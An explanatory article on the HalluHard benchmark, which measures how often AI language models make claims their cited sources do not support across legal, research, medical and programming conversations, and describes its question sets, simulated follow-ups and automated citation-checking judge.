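# The HalluHard benchmark of hallucination in AI conversations

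## What counts as a hallucination, and why a new test was made

HalluHard is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, that measures how often AI language models make claims their cited sources do not support. The best model in its first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, failed on about 30% of the items judged. Without web search, the same model failed on 60%.

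Dongyang Fan, Sebastien Delsad, Nicolas Flammarion and Maksym Andriushchenko released HalluHard on 1 February 2026. The four are from EPFL in Lausanne, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and each one starts a conversation of three questions and three answers. All the models tested came out between August and December 2025, so the scores apply to that generation.

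"Hallucination" usually means an unsupported statement that a language model makes fluently and confidently. Researchers use the word loosely, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

### Where unsupported statements come from

A language model learns by predicting the next word across a large body of text, and it stores a good deal of information in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no label in that text marks a statement as true or false. The model gets only examples of fluent writing and learns to produce more of the same. Large models rarely make mistakes in spelling or matching brackets, because these follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday does not. If the date appeared once in the training text, or never, the model can still produce a well-formed sentence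 with a guessed date in it.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked language models for facts about Adam Kalai himself. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title, but none got the title or year right.

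They also proved that a certain amount of this is unavoidable in a model fresh from its first stage of training (pretraining), even if the training text contains no errors. The proof turns writing into a yes-or-no test. Take a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors, and count the model as accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

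$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_iiv is the share of the mixture it misjudges (the letters stand for "is it valid"), |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. With birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the |V|/|E| term is tiny, and Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after ordinary pretraining. What remains is the first term: a model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones will generate wrong ones. For facts of this patternless kind they get a concrete floor. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. (A model that always replies "I don't know" escapes, but only by failing to fit its training text.)

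Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think the usual scoring discourages this, because it gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini had higher accuracy than its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24% to 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined the rest.

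### Two places where support can come from

A model can answer from what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters and fixed once training ends. It can also use the context, which includes the user's question, any document the user has pasted in, the earlier turns of the conversation, and whatever a tool fetches.

Web search adds pages to the model's context without changing its parameters. The model can use and link to these pages, which is why the search tool announced in OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) returns answers with inline citations. The model may still report the pages inaccurately.

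Thinking helps in a different way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes models that produce a long internal chain of reasoning before they reply, and that learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. This reasoning adds no new facts by itself, but it gives the model a chance to notice that a half-remembered case name does not fit or, where search is available, to search again. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right, while gpt-5-main, the faster model that handles most queries, got 46%. The gap is modest, and thinking may not account for all of it because these are separate models.

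Fan and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the context supports it. This definition concerns support, which is not quite the same as truth, and they classify several other kinds of mistake separately. If a search returns a page with the wrong dose of a drug and the model repeats that dose faithfully, the error is in the retrieval. If a model recites an old guideline because its training data ended before the guideline changed, the problem is stale data. If it draws a bad conclusion from well-supported facts, the problem is faulty reasoning.

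Many other researchers define hallucination differently. Kalai and colleagues count plausible falsehoods, and mention "not grounded in the training data" as a common alternative. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, include any output that is factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, if it could alter a clinical decision. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations in that study traced 64–72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning, which Fan and colleagues would put in another category, so the two studies' hallucination rates cannot be compared. Press coverage also tends to blur the difference. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported HalluHard's 30% as the share of cases in which the model produces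 "incorrect information", but a claim can be correct and still lack support in the cited source.

### Why the test asks for citations

The closest forerunner of this definition comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. *HalluLens* argues that hallucination should be kept separate from factuality, which is agreement with the world. It defines hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to, either its training data (extrinsic) or its input (intrinsic). The paper illustrates this with the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data stops in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Games. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, but it is not a hallucination because it fits the training data. Another model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where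 they took place according to the document. If it answers Paris, which is where they were really held, it is hallucinating because the answer contradicts the document.

The distinction is clear, but nobody can apply it directly to extrinsic hallucinations. Developers of leading models mostly keep their training text private. Even with the full text, deciding whether some passage among trillions of words supports a given paraphrase would be a research project in itself.

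Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data. They assume that most advanced models were trained on it, generate questions from its articles, and treat disagreement with an article as disagreement with the training data. One of their tasks asks for short answers and another for long ones. A third asks about things that do not exist, such as a made-up Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, to test what models do when their training data has nothing on the subject. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) makes the same assumption about Wikipedia, and its test of stored knowledge includes only questions whose answers Wikipedia explicitly supports.

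Wikipedia seems a reasonable stand-in for short questions. If the model's date differs from the article's, something has gone wrong. Long answers are harder to check because they contain many claims that the article does not cover, which the model may have learned from a court opinion or a journal. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which uses HalluLens in its experiments, acknowledges that the approximation is imperfect for long-form text, citing HalluHard as support. Wikipedia would also be a poor reference for HalluHard's subjects, such as the holding of a particular court case or the details of a research paper.

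Fan and colleagues therefore check claims against cited sources instead of the training data. They instruct the model to put a citation next to each factual claim, and an automatic judge then searches for the cited source and reads it. A patient person with a browser could do the same check, whereas it is impossible in practice to find out whether an unseen training corpus supports a claim. However, the score no longer matches the definition exactly, because a claim that is true and correctly recalled from the training data still fails if the model cites the wrong source for it. Programming questions are an exception to the citation rule, and for these the judge checks whether the answer uses packages or functions that do not exist.

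Citations are also worth testing in their own right, since a lawyer or doctor will want to follow them up. According to a *Nature* report reposted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, without internet access GPT-5 fabricated or muddled half as many citations as the older GPT-4o, but still got 39% of them wrong.

### The older tests had run out of room

The other reason for a new benchmark was that leading models already scored close to the maximum on the existing ones. Such benchmarks, which researchers call saturated, can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

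The clearest case is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues presented in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Its 4,326 questions each have one indisputable answer, for example, who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). To make the test hard, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got it wrong. A second person also had to arrive at the same answer independently. In November 2024, GPT-4o scored 38%, and o1-preview, the best model in the paper, scored 43%.

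Four months later OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview, a version of GPT-4o with web search. GPT-5-thinking with search later reached 95.1%, according to the HalluHard paper, as cited by The Decoder. Scores can't meaningfully go much higher, because some of the questions are faulty. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and 56 of the answers were marked wrong. Of these, 15 were grading mistakes and 13 were the third person's mistakes, such as giving only a year when the question asked for the full date. The other 28 came from defects in the questions, mostly ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradict each other. This gives the test an estimated error rate of about 3%, which would account for more than half of the 4.9 points that GPT-5-thinking missed. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) also found wrong labels,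 along with redundant questions and an uneven choice of topics, and cut the set to 1,000 questions.

Models saturated SimpleQA only with the help of search, though. From memory alone, gpt-5-thinking scored only the 55% given above, so in 2025 models still had plenty of room to improve on the test without search. With search, SimpleQA mostly measures whether a model can look up an answer, which is easy because Wikipedia is among the sources for roughly 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

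LongFact, which tests detailed answers about a specific object or a broad concept, left even less room for improvement. OpenAI graded it by having its o3 model list the factual claims in each answer and check them on the web in batches of ten, instead of using SAFE, the automatic checker that came with LongFact. With browsing switched off, OpenAI measured an error rate of 1.1% for gpt-5-thinking on the questions about concepts and 1.4% on those about objects. GPT-4o, which is more than a year older, had an error rate of 1.1% on objects, even though it gave wrong answers to 61% of SimpleQA. A likely explanation is that an open request for detail doesn't require particular facts, so the model can fill its answer with ones that appeared often in training.

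A short question with one answer removes that choice, but it leaves most of ordinary use untested. The answer contains a single claim, so the model doesn't have to decide what else to include or tie anything to a source, and there is no follow-up question in which it could repeat an early mistake. Wei and colleagues said they did not know whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) have since compared the two directly in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They asked 16 models the same factual questions, once in isolation and once as part of a longer request, using 600 queries in all. The answers disagreed systematically. For example, a model could give Einstein's date of birth when asked for it but fail to give the same date in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where in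 the long answer a fact came up, and after one wrong answer the next was more likely to be wrong too.

HalluHard tests long answers, sources and follow-up questions together, and the first models tested were far from saturating it. Their hallucination rates ranged from 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search to 85% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. GPT-5-thinking, which has an error rate of about 1% on LongFact, had a rate of 65% on HalluHard without search. Much of that gap must come from HalluHard's stricter requirements, since LongFact doesn't require citations.

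## The questions and the three-turn conversations

HalluHard fixes only the first question of each conversation, called the seed question. There are 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. A language model called the user model writes the two follow-up questions during the test, after reading what the model being tested (the target model) has answered. Each conversation has three answers, so one full run produces 2,850. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the four sets and say that domain experts reviewed all the generated seed questions.

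### Legal questions

Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial AI research tools for lawyers on 202 questions meant to resemble real legal research. They registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Fan and colleagues used four of their question types, because these call for open-ended answers:

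- Bar Exam questions come from a multiple-choice practice exam, with the choices removed. In one, a man tries to burn down his own warehouse, wrongly believing that this counts as arson, and the fuse fails. Has he committed attempted arson?
- Rule QA questions ask for a well-established rule, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law.
- SCALR questions are lightly reworded versions of the questions before the US Supreme Court in cases it decided between 2000 and 2019.
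- Changes in Law questions have answers that a recent appeals court ruling altered. One is whether a private person in the Eighth Circuit can sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act.

HalluHard's legal seeds exclude trick questions and questions with one-line answers, such as the year of a decision. One of the excluded trick questions was a request for a case to support charging a passer-by with theft for blocking the sun from someone's solar panels.

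Fan and colleagues also had a language model write 50 comparable questions from past California bar exams, and a law student checked them. The paper's sample legal question is in this exam style. A mechanic on trial for assaulting a nurse calls a witness, who will testify that, on the night before the crime, the mechanic said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to decide whether the testimony is admissible. A good answer has to discuss hearsay and the exception for statements about a person's plans, both of which have rules and cases to cite.

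Since 50 of the questions were generated, about 200 should come from Magesh and colleagues, but their appendix lists only 81 questions of the four types. Fan and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have taken more questions from LegalBench, a larger collection of legal tasks that Rule QA and SCALR originally come from.

### Research, medical and programming questions

GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote the research set's questions from the abstracts of papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. Half the papers have between 5 and 30 citations, which Fan and colleagues call niche, and half have more than 1,000. The sample question is about survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event such as death. It covers how these methods handle censored observations (people who had not had the event when observation ended) and how they relate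 explanatory variables to survival.

This question doesn't mention a paper, and any good textbook covers it. A question written from an abstract with ten citations may also have an answer in well-known sources, so the citation count is only a rough guide to how obscure the required knowledge is. Fan and colleagues do not report separate scores for the two halves, so readers cannot tell from the main results whether niche papers led to more hallucinations. They test niche facts in a separate experiment with short questions. C4DT's *HalluHard* (2026), a catalogue entry from EPFL's Center for Digital Trust, lists public scripts for generating answers, judging them and creating reports. Someone who knew which abstract each question came from could use these scripts to compare the two halves.

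The medical questions start from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. Fan and colleagues chose guidelines so that the judge could check the citations. They downloaded the documents as PDFs, converted them to text and had GPT-5-mini write questions in the style of a written exam. Their sample question is about protein kinase inhibitors, drugs that block enzymes many tumours need to grow. It asks the model to discuss their role in cancer treatment "according to authoritative guidelines", including how they work, their typical targets with examples, and the implications for clinical use. A proper answer takes more than a sentence, and the model could make a mistake about any drug or target it names.

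For programming, Fan and colleagues followed the method of *Importing Phantoms* (2025), in which Krishna, Galinkin, Derczynski and Martin studied invented software packages. The questions cover Python and the less common languages Scala, R and Elixir. The sample question requests five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, in which computers in a group spread updates by passing them from one to another. If a model can name only three such libraries, its answer must either acknowledge the shortfall or include two invented ones.

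### Why the source material is old

The research papers date from 2023 at the latest, and the medical guidelines were public before 2023. Fan and colleagues wanted papers that the models could have seen in training, because a mistake about a paper published after a model's training data ended would mostly reflect the age of that data.

Among the models with known training data cut-offs, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini have the earliest, 31 May 2024, and GPT-5.2 has the latest, 31 August 2025. Even the newest papers had therefore been public for about five months before the earliest cut-off. The cut-offs of the DeepSeek models and GLM-4.7 are unknown, but these models came out in December 2025, so the material probably predates their cut-offs too. The HalluHard paper gives no date limit for the legal questions, but Magesh and colleagues registered theirs in March 2024, also before the earliest known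 cut-off.

Date limits mean only that a model could have learned the material. A paper with five citations may appear once in the training data or not at all, and a model trained on it may have retained nothing useful. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as niche depends on each model's training data. The limits apply only to the seed questions, so the user model can ask about later developments and the target model can cite newer work.

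Old material also causes a problem in fields where the rules change. Magesh and colleagues marked an answer as hallucinated if it was legally wrong, even when the model described a real source accurately. HalluHard checks only whether the cited source supports the claim, so a model can pass if it accurately describes an outdated ruling on the Voting Rights Act but misses the newer one. The Changes in Law questions were written to catch this mistake, so they lose much of their purpose in HalluHard.

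### How a conversation runs

Each conversation has five steps:

1. The target model receives the seed question and answers it.
2. The user model reads the question and answer, and writes a follow-up question.
3. The target model receives the whole conversation so far, including the new question, and answers.
4. The user model reads both questions and both answers, and writes a second follow-up.
5. The target model again receives everything and gives its third answer.

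The project's website, *HalluHard*, presents this as a loop. Write $q_i$ for the question in turn $i$, $r_i$ for the answer and $H_i$ for the conversation up to that point. The first turn gives $H_1 = (q_1, r_1)$. For the second and third turns,

$$q_i = \text{User}(H_{i-1}), \qquad r_i = \text{Target}(H_{i-1}, q_i), \qquad H_i = H_{i-1} \cup (q_i, r_i)$$

The judge evaluates the conversation after it is finished, so nobody corrects a mistake between turns. If the target model invents a court case in its first answer, the case stays in the history that both models read, and the user model might ask for more detail about it. The seed questions contain no deliberate false premises, but a follow-up can take a false premise from an earlier answer.

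The website illustrates the loop with a short conversation about hallucination. The user first asks what it means when people say that language models hallucinate, and then asks for a straightforward benchmark. The model recommends SimpleQA and cites the right paper, but wrongly says that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA's creators required answers that do not change over time. The user accepts the recommendation without noticing the error, remarks that SimpleQA is rather simplistic, and asks about open-ended answers instead.

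Fan and colleagues give the user model fairly loose instructions. In the legal version, they tell it to write one natural, engaging question that a legal practitioner or student might ask next. The question should build on the discussion without being too repetitive, show real interest, and be specific and focused on "legal precedents, cases, or principles". They don't tell the user model to set traps or to check whether the earlier answers were true.

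The request for specific questions about precedents probably makes the conversation harder as it goes on. A seed question might be about a general rule of evidence, which any textbook explains. A follow-up might be about how courts have applied one exception to that rule, which fewer texts discuss. Later answers could then contain more mistakes because the questions are harder, even if earlier mistakes don't influence the model.

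### What the demand for citations does

Fan and colleagues attach an instruction to the seed question and to both follow-ups. In the legal version, they tell the model to cite relevant cases or law articles, if any exist, with the exact page or paragraph. Every sentence that relies on a legal authority or an outside factual source "must end with an inline citation". The model may add a list of references at the end, but only of works it has cited in the text.

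Elsewhere in the paper, Fan and colleagues write that they require verbatim quotations from sources, but the instruction they print requires only citations. The judge could search a document for an exact quotation, but it has to assess whether a paraphrase matches the source's meaning.

Requests for citations are common in tests of this kind. Magesh and colleagues also told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so that its answers could be compared with those of the legal tools. Fan and colleagues neither discourage hedging nor explicitly invite the model to say "I don't know", although the judge does not count such a reply as a hallucination.

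The instruction makes the task much harder for a model without web search. In the question about the mechanic, for example, a model could explain the hearsay rule correctly from memory. But to follow the instruction, it also has to give case names, volume numbers, page numbers and years, which even a lawyer would struggle to do without a library. These are arbitrary facts, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' example, so a model can't work them out from a general understanding of evidence law.

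The instruction can also make a true statement fail. A model may have learned the statement from hundreds of texts without retaining where it appeared, and then cite a real, relevant paper that does not contain it.

The instruction could also have the opposite effect if it leads a model to leave out claims it has no source for. Fan and colleagues do not report a run without the instruction, so their results do not show whether it raises or lowers the hallucination rate, or by how much.

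The HalluHard results show that garbled citations are only part of the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions without web search, 39% of its claims cited a work that did not exist as described, and 84% failed in total. More than half of the failed claims therefore cited a real work that did not fully support them. Some of these may be true statements with a poorly chosen source. The scores without search are best read as the failure rate of claims paired with their citations, which will be higher than the rate of false claims.

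### How close this is to real use

HalluHard is closer to ordinary use than earlier tests because it involves long answers and follow-up questions. Its choice of questions also seems fairer than in SimpleQA, where Wei and colleagues kept only questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. Fan and colleagues chose difficult fields, but they do not describe removing questions that models answered well.

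The simulated user is less convincing. People who consult a chatbot about a legal or medical problem usually describe their own situation, often vaguely, and may paste in a letter or a test result. HalluHard's seed questions are mostly tidy and read like exam questions. The simulated user is also unusually trusting. A lawyer who had never heard of a cited case might look it up and object, which would give the target model a chance to correct itself. Few people would insist on a citation for every factual sentence, although a lawyer drafting a brief or a researcher writing a literature review might come close.

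Because the follow-ups depend on the earlier answers, two target models get the same seed question but usually different second and third questions. With enough conversations, chance differences should roughly cancel out, but systematic ones will not. For example, if one model gives detailed, technical answers and another gives short, general ones, the user model will probably ask the first model harder follow-ups, which may make its score worse. Fixed follow-ups would avoid this, but they would often make no sense after a particular answer. Fan and colleagues plot the scores for each turn separately, and the first-turn scores are the cleanest comparison between models because every model starts from the same questions.

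A language model also wrote all the research and medical seed questions and 50 of the legal ones, at least 550 of the 950 in total. Generated questions tend to be well-formed and to cover a topic evenly, whereas a researcher with a real problem may ask something narrow or badly phrased. GPT-5-mini wrote 500 of the questions and is also one of the models tested. Any advantage this gave it was small, since without web search it hallucinated on about 93% of the claims judged in both research and medicine. The larger GPT-5 hallucinated less on research questions and about as much on medical ones.

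## How each cited claim is checked

For legal, research and medical questions, HalluHard's automatic judge breaks each answer into claims and compares them with the sources the model cited. It checks reference grounding, which is whether the cited source exists and matches the details in the citation, and content grounding, which is whether the source fully supports what the model says about it. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

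Fan and colleagues built this judge to work in four stages. It extracts the claims, searches for the sources, chooses the relevant passages and gives a verdict. For code, they use a separate procedure that examines the whole answer at once.

### Extracting the claims

In the first stage, a language model called the extractor follows written instructions to extract a list of claims from an answer. Fan and colleagues print the legal version of these instructions and describe the research and medical versions as similar.

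Each entry in the list records the type of source (a case or a statute, for example), the passage from the answer, the source's name as written in the answer, and the content attributed to the source. The extractor must copy all this from the answer without adding anything.

An entry needs both a citation and a statement that the citation supports. The extractor therefore skips bare citations, such as a "see also" list or a bibliography entry that nothing in the text refers to. If the model puts its citations at the end of the answer, the extractor uses only those clearly linked to a statement and must leave out the rest instead of guessing. A numbered marker is a clear enough link, and so is a short name like "Brown" that the list at the end gives in full. The extractor also skips hedges and expressions of uncertainty.

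These rules let some false statements through. If a model misstates a rule of law and cites nothing for it, the judge never checks the statement, even though the model was instructed to cite its sources. A model that invents a case but says it isn't sure what the case held might also go uncaught. SimpleQA, by Wei and colleagues, is stricter about hedged errors. One of its questions asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. The grader marks an answer incorrect if it also names Virgil van Dijk, even if the model says that it is "not totally sure".

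Fan and colleagues call the extracted claims atomic, meaning that each is a single checkable statement. The legal instructions, though, call for a single reference per entry. A sentence that cites two cases becomes two entries, but a sentence that attributes three things to one case can stay whole. This makes long sentences riskier for the model, because the judge later requires support for every part.

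The extractor rarely misses a qualifying claim. Two postgraduate students independently extracted the claims from ten research answers and agreed on 120. The extractor found all 120 and eight more. Both students had overlooked three of the eight, one student had overlooked another four, and the last was the extractor's mistake.

To save money, Fan and colleagues pick up to five of the listed claims at random from each answer and check only those.

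### Searching for the source

The second stage starts with one claim and its citation. Another language model, the planner, writes a search query and sends it to Serper, a service that returns Google results to programs. Each search returns five results. The planner marks the most promising ones for reading in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF. It then decides whether it has enough evidence to check the claim. If not, it refines the query and searches again, for up to five rounds in total. One claim can use up to 25 search results and about 15 full documents.

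The main risk at this stage is that the judge fails to find a real source. In an example Fan and colleagues give from the legal set, a model cited *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a 2003 decision by a federal appeals court, as 339 F.3d 388, which means page 388 of volume 339 of the Federal Reporter, third series. The judge found a copy of the opinion on FindLaw, a free legal website, with the right court and date, but failed the reference because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers from the pages it had. A human annotator found that the citation was correct, including the exact pages for the point in question.

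In a sample of 100 legal claims, thin search results like this were the most common cause of wrong verdicts on references. Such errors make the tested model look worse than it is. They probably affect old or obscure sources most, since fewer web pages mention them.

The judge must also be able to open the pages it finds. Fan and colleagues did not test Google's Gemini models with web search because Gemini's search tool returned links that the judge could not open, so it could not have checked the pages the models had used.

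### Choosing the passages

The third stage shortens the documents enough for a language model to read them carefully. The judge extracts the text from the web pages and PDFs, merges it and cuts it into blocks. An embedding model then picks the blocks most relevant to the claim. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, so a program can find a passage on the right subject even if it shares few words with the claim. Fan and colleagues use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and cap the selection at roughly 1,500 words.

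The 1,500 words may be a good part of a short court opinion, but they are a small fraction of a long review article, and the decisive sentence could be in a block that the embedding model didn't select. A qualification can also be some distance from the result it qualifies. The judge probably can't use evidence that appears only in a chart, because it works from extracted text.

A short selection also makes it hard to establish that a source does *not* contain something. In one research answer, a model cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on teaching physics. When students struggle, the teacher should ask guiding questions such as "What principle applies here?" instead of solving the problem for them. The judge accepted that the book presents struggle as a chance to learn, but failed the claim because the sample questions "are not explicit in Dweck (2006)". It may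 well be right about that. But a few pages of text can't show what is missing from a whole book, so the judge must have relied on summaries of the book, on its own memory or on an assumption. (The human annotators accepted the claim because they were content with a fair application of Dweck's ideas.)

If the search has not produced enough evidence, the judge flags the claim for different handling in the last stage.

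### Giving the verdict

In the last stage, GPT-5-mini with thinking turned on takes the claim and the selected passages and returns a verdict on the reference, a verdict on the content and an overall decision. If it can't decide from the passages, a fallback language model runs its own web searches and chooses which pages to open. Fan and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

The judge is GPT-5-mini, which did badly as a target model. But judging is easier than answering from memory, because the judge only has to compare a statement with a passage it is given.

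The legal instructions tell the model to deal with abstentions before anything else. These are statements in which the target model says that it lacks access to a source, needs to check it or is unsure what it holds. The judge records them as abstentions, not hallucinations. Most should already be gone by this point because the extractor skips them. For everything else, the rules are strict:

- Every detail in the citation has to be correct. For a court case, this covers the names of the parties and their order, the volume, the abbreviation of the law report, the first page, the court and the year, as far as the model gave them. If the model gave an exact page for its point, that has to be right too.
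- The judge may not repair a citation. Even if a typing error leaves no doubt about which case the model meant, the reference fails. It also fails if the details fit several sources and the judge can't tell which one is meant.
- The source has to support the whole statement. If a statement has several parts, each needs support, and partial support counts as none. The model may paraphrase, but only if the meaning is clearly the same, and the judge may not infer anything that the source leaves unstated.
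- If the reference fails, the content fails as well, because there is no verified source to support it.

The instructions use *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), as a sample citation. A model that describes this school segregation ruling perfectly but dates it to 1955 counts as having hallucinated. Fan and colleagues found the judge equally strict with research papers. It rejected a reference to a 1992 physics education article that a human annotator accepted, because the model gave the pages as 637–644 and the publisher lists 637–645.

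This gives vague citations some advantage, because a full citation has many details that could be wrong and a case name alone has only one. But a citation also fails if it could refer to several sources.

The published results give separate failure rates for references and content, but under the last rule the content rate includes claims that failed only because the citation was wrong. Subtracting the reference rate from the content rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them. The content rate should also equal the overall hallucination rate. For research questions the two are close but differ by up to 1.5 percentage points, a gap that Fan and colleagues do not explain.

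If a site blocks access or doesn't respond, the judge marks both checks as not applicable and does not count a hallucination. If the search turns up no matching source, the reference fails. The judge may therefore penalize a model for a correct citation to an obscure case but not for a false claim about an article on a blocked page.

Some verdicts may not follow the printed instructions word for word. These instructions tell the model always to search the web, which suits the fallback better than a model given a fixed set of passages. Fan and colleagues do not say whether the wording differs between the two cases.

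### An example: the SimpleQA claim

Fan and colleagues illustrate the verdict with the false statement about SimpleQA from their sample conversation. The model wrote that SimpleQA "gathers challenging fact-seeking questions that cover diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge", and cited "Wei et al., 2024".

The extractor accepts this sentence because it has a citation and says something about the cited work. The citation alone is ambiguous, because a different Wei was the first author of the paper that introduced LongFact, also in 2024. In the sample conversation on the benchmark's website, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the model cites both papers as "Wei et al., 2024", one in its second answer and the other in its third. Only the name SimpleQA shows which paper this claim is about. The judge identifies the paper as *Measuring short-form factuality in large language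 models* and passes the reference.

The content is mostly right. The questions are factual and challenging, and they cover diverse topics, with 858 on science and technology, 709 on politics, 550 on art, and the rest on other subjects.

The last two words are wrong, since SimpleQA's answers are not supposed to change. Wei and colleagues give the example of asking who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*. The answer could change with each new season, so the question has to name one, such as season 13. They did not allow writers to add "as of 2023" instead. A second person then checked whether each answer would last, and Wei and colleagues removed the questions that failed.

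The judge therefore fails the content, and the whole claim counts as a hallucination although most of it is accurate. A reader would have learned something true about SimpleQA's difficulty and variety, but would have been wrong to choose it to test a model's knowledge of current events.

Someone who read only the abstract of the SimpleQA paper could easily have missed this and taken the whole sentence for a fair summary. The abstract mentions that the questions are challenging and have a single answer, but not that the answers must stay the same, a requirement given in the section on how the questions were written.

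### Why search snippets were not enough

Most earlier work on long answers used LongFact's checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE also starts by splitting an answer into separate facts. For each fact, a language model writes a Google query, then writes further queries based on what it has found so far. After five searches, the model decides whether the results support the fact. According to Bang and colleagues, the original version used GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older OpenAI model, and the same Serper service that HalluHard uses.

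SAFE was designed to check whether anything in the search results supports a fact, so the answer doesn't need to contain citations. HalluHard instead checks the specific source cited for the claim. A true statement with the wrong source can therefore pass SAFE's original test but fail HalluHard's.

SAFE always runs five searches, whereas HalluHard's planner can stop as soon as it has enough information. The more important difference is that SAFE never opens the pages it finds. Serper returns each page's title, some details about it and a snippet (the few lines of text that appear under a link in Google), and SAFE bases its decision on these snippets.

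Snippets are usually enough for a fact that an encyclopedia states in one sentence. They work less well when the evidence is in a table, a footnote or a late section of a long paper. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE may reject a true claim because the supporting passage never appears in a snippet, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to support it.

Their example of a wrongly rejected claim comes from particle physics. The cited source is a long review by Doršner, Fajfer and colleagues (2016), *Physics of leptoquarks in precision experiments and at particle colliders*. Leptoquarks are hypothetical particles that could turn quarks, the building blocks of protons and neutrons, into leptons, the family that includes electrons and muons. The model claimed that certain leptoquarks can contribute to the rare decay of a particle called the B_s meson into two muons, either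 directly ("at tree level") or through more complicated processes called loops.

SAFE rejected the claim on the grounds that the snippets showed only a general review of leptoquark physics and did not confirm this statement. It also reported that it had not retrieved the full text.

The snippets fell short because the review's abstract mentions B meson decays only as one item in a list of measurements that limit what leptoquarks could do. In the section on rare meson decays, which starts on page 38, Doršner and colleagues explain that the established theory of particle physics allows these decays only through loops, if at all, while leptoquarks could cause them at tree level, which makes the decays a sensitive test for leptoquarks. A few pages later, they discuss the decay of the B_s meson into two muons. HalluHard's judge retrieved the full text and passed the claim, and the human annotators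 agreed.

Fan and colleagues examined the cases in which their judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong. In about half, SAFE had too little text to work with, as in the leptoquark example. The rest depended on how closely a claim has to follow its source's wording, which access to the full text does not settle. Overall, HalluHard's judge agreed with the human annotators on content somewhat more often than SAFE did.

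Checking the full text of sources matters more for HalluHard than it did for LongFact. LongFact's questions mostly concern well-documented subjects, so a good snippet is often available. HalluHard's questions require detailed statements about court opinions, papers and guidelines, and a checker limited to snippets would probably reject many correct ones, making the benchmark look harder than it is.

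### Time and cost

Fan and colleagues compared the cost of HalluHard's judge with that of two others, SAFE and an OpenAI model that searches the web by itself. They ran all three on ten research answers containing about 120 claims. HalluHard's judge took roughly as long as the OpenAI judge but cost about a third as much. Its Serper searches cost about $0.11 in total, or a tenth of a cent per claim, and the rest of the cost was for GPT-5-mini.

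The saving probably comes from the pipeline's built-in limits. A model that searches freely may read several long pages before it decides, and its user pays for all that text. HalluHard's judge reads about 1,500 selected words per claim and searches freely only when those words aren't enough to decide.

Human checking would be far slower, since the two annotators needed around ten hours for the same ten answers. They had to understand the academic papers before judging the claims. Fan and colleagues judged up to 4,500 legal, research and medical claims for each of 17 model configurations. The searches for a single configuration would cost around $4, but checking its claims at the annotators' pace would take about 375 hours.

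## How code answers are checked

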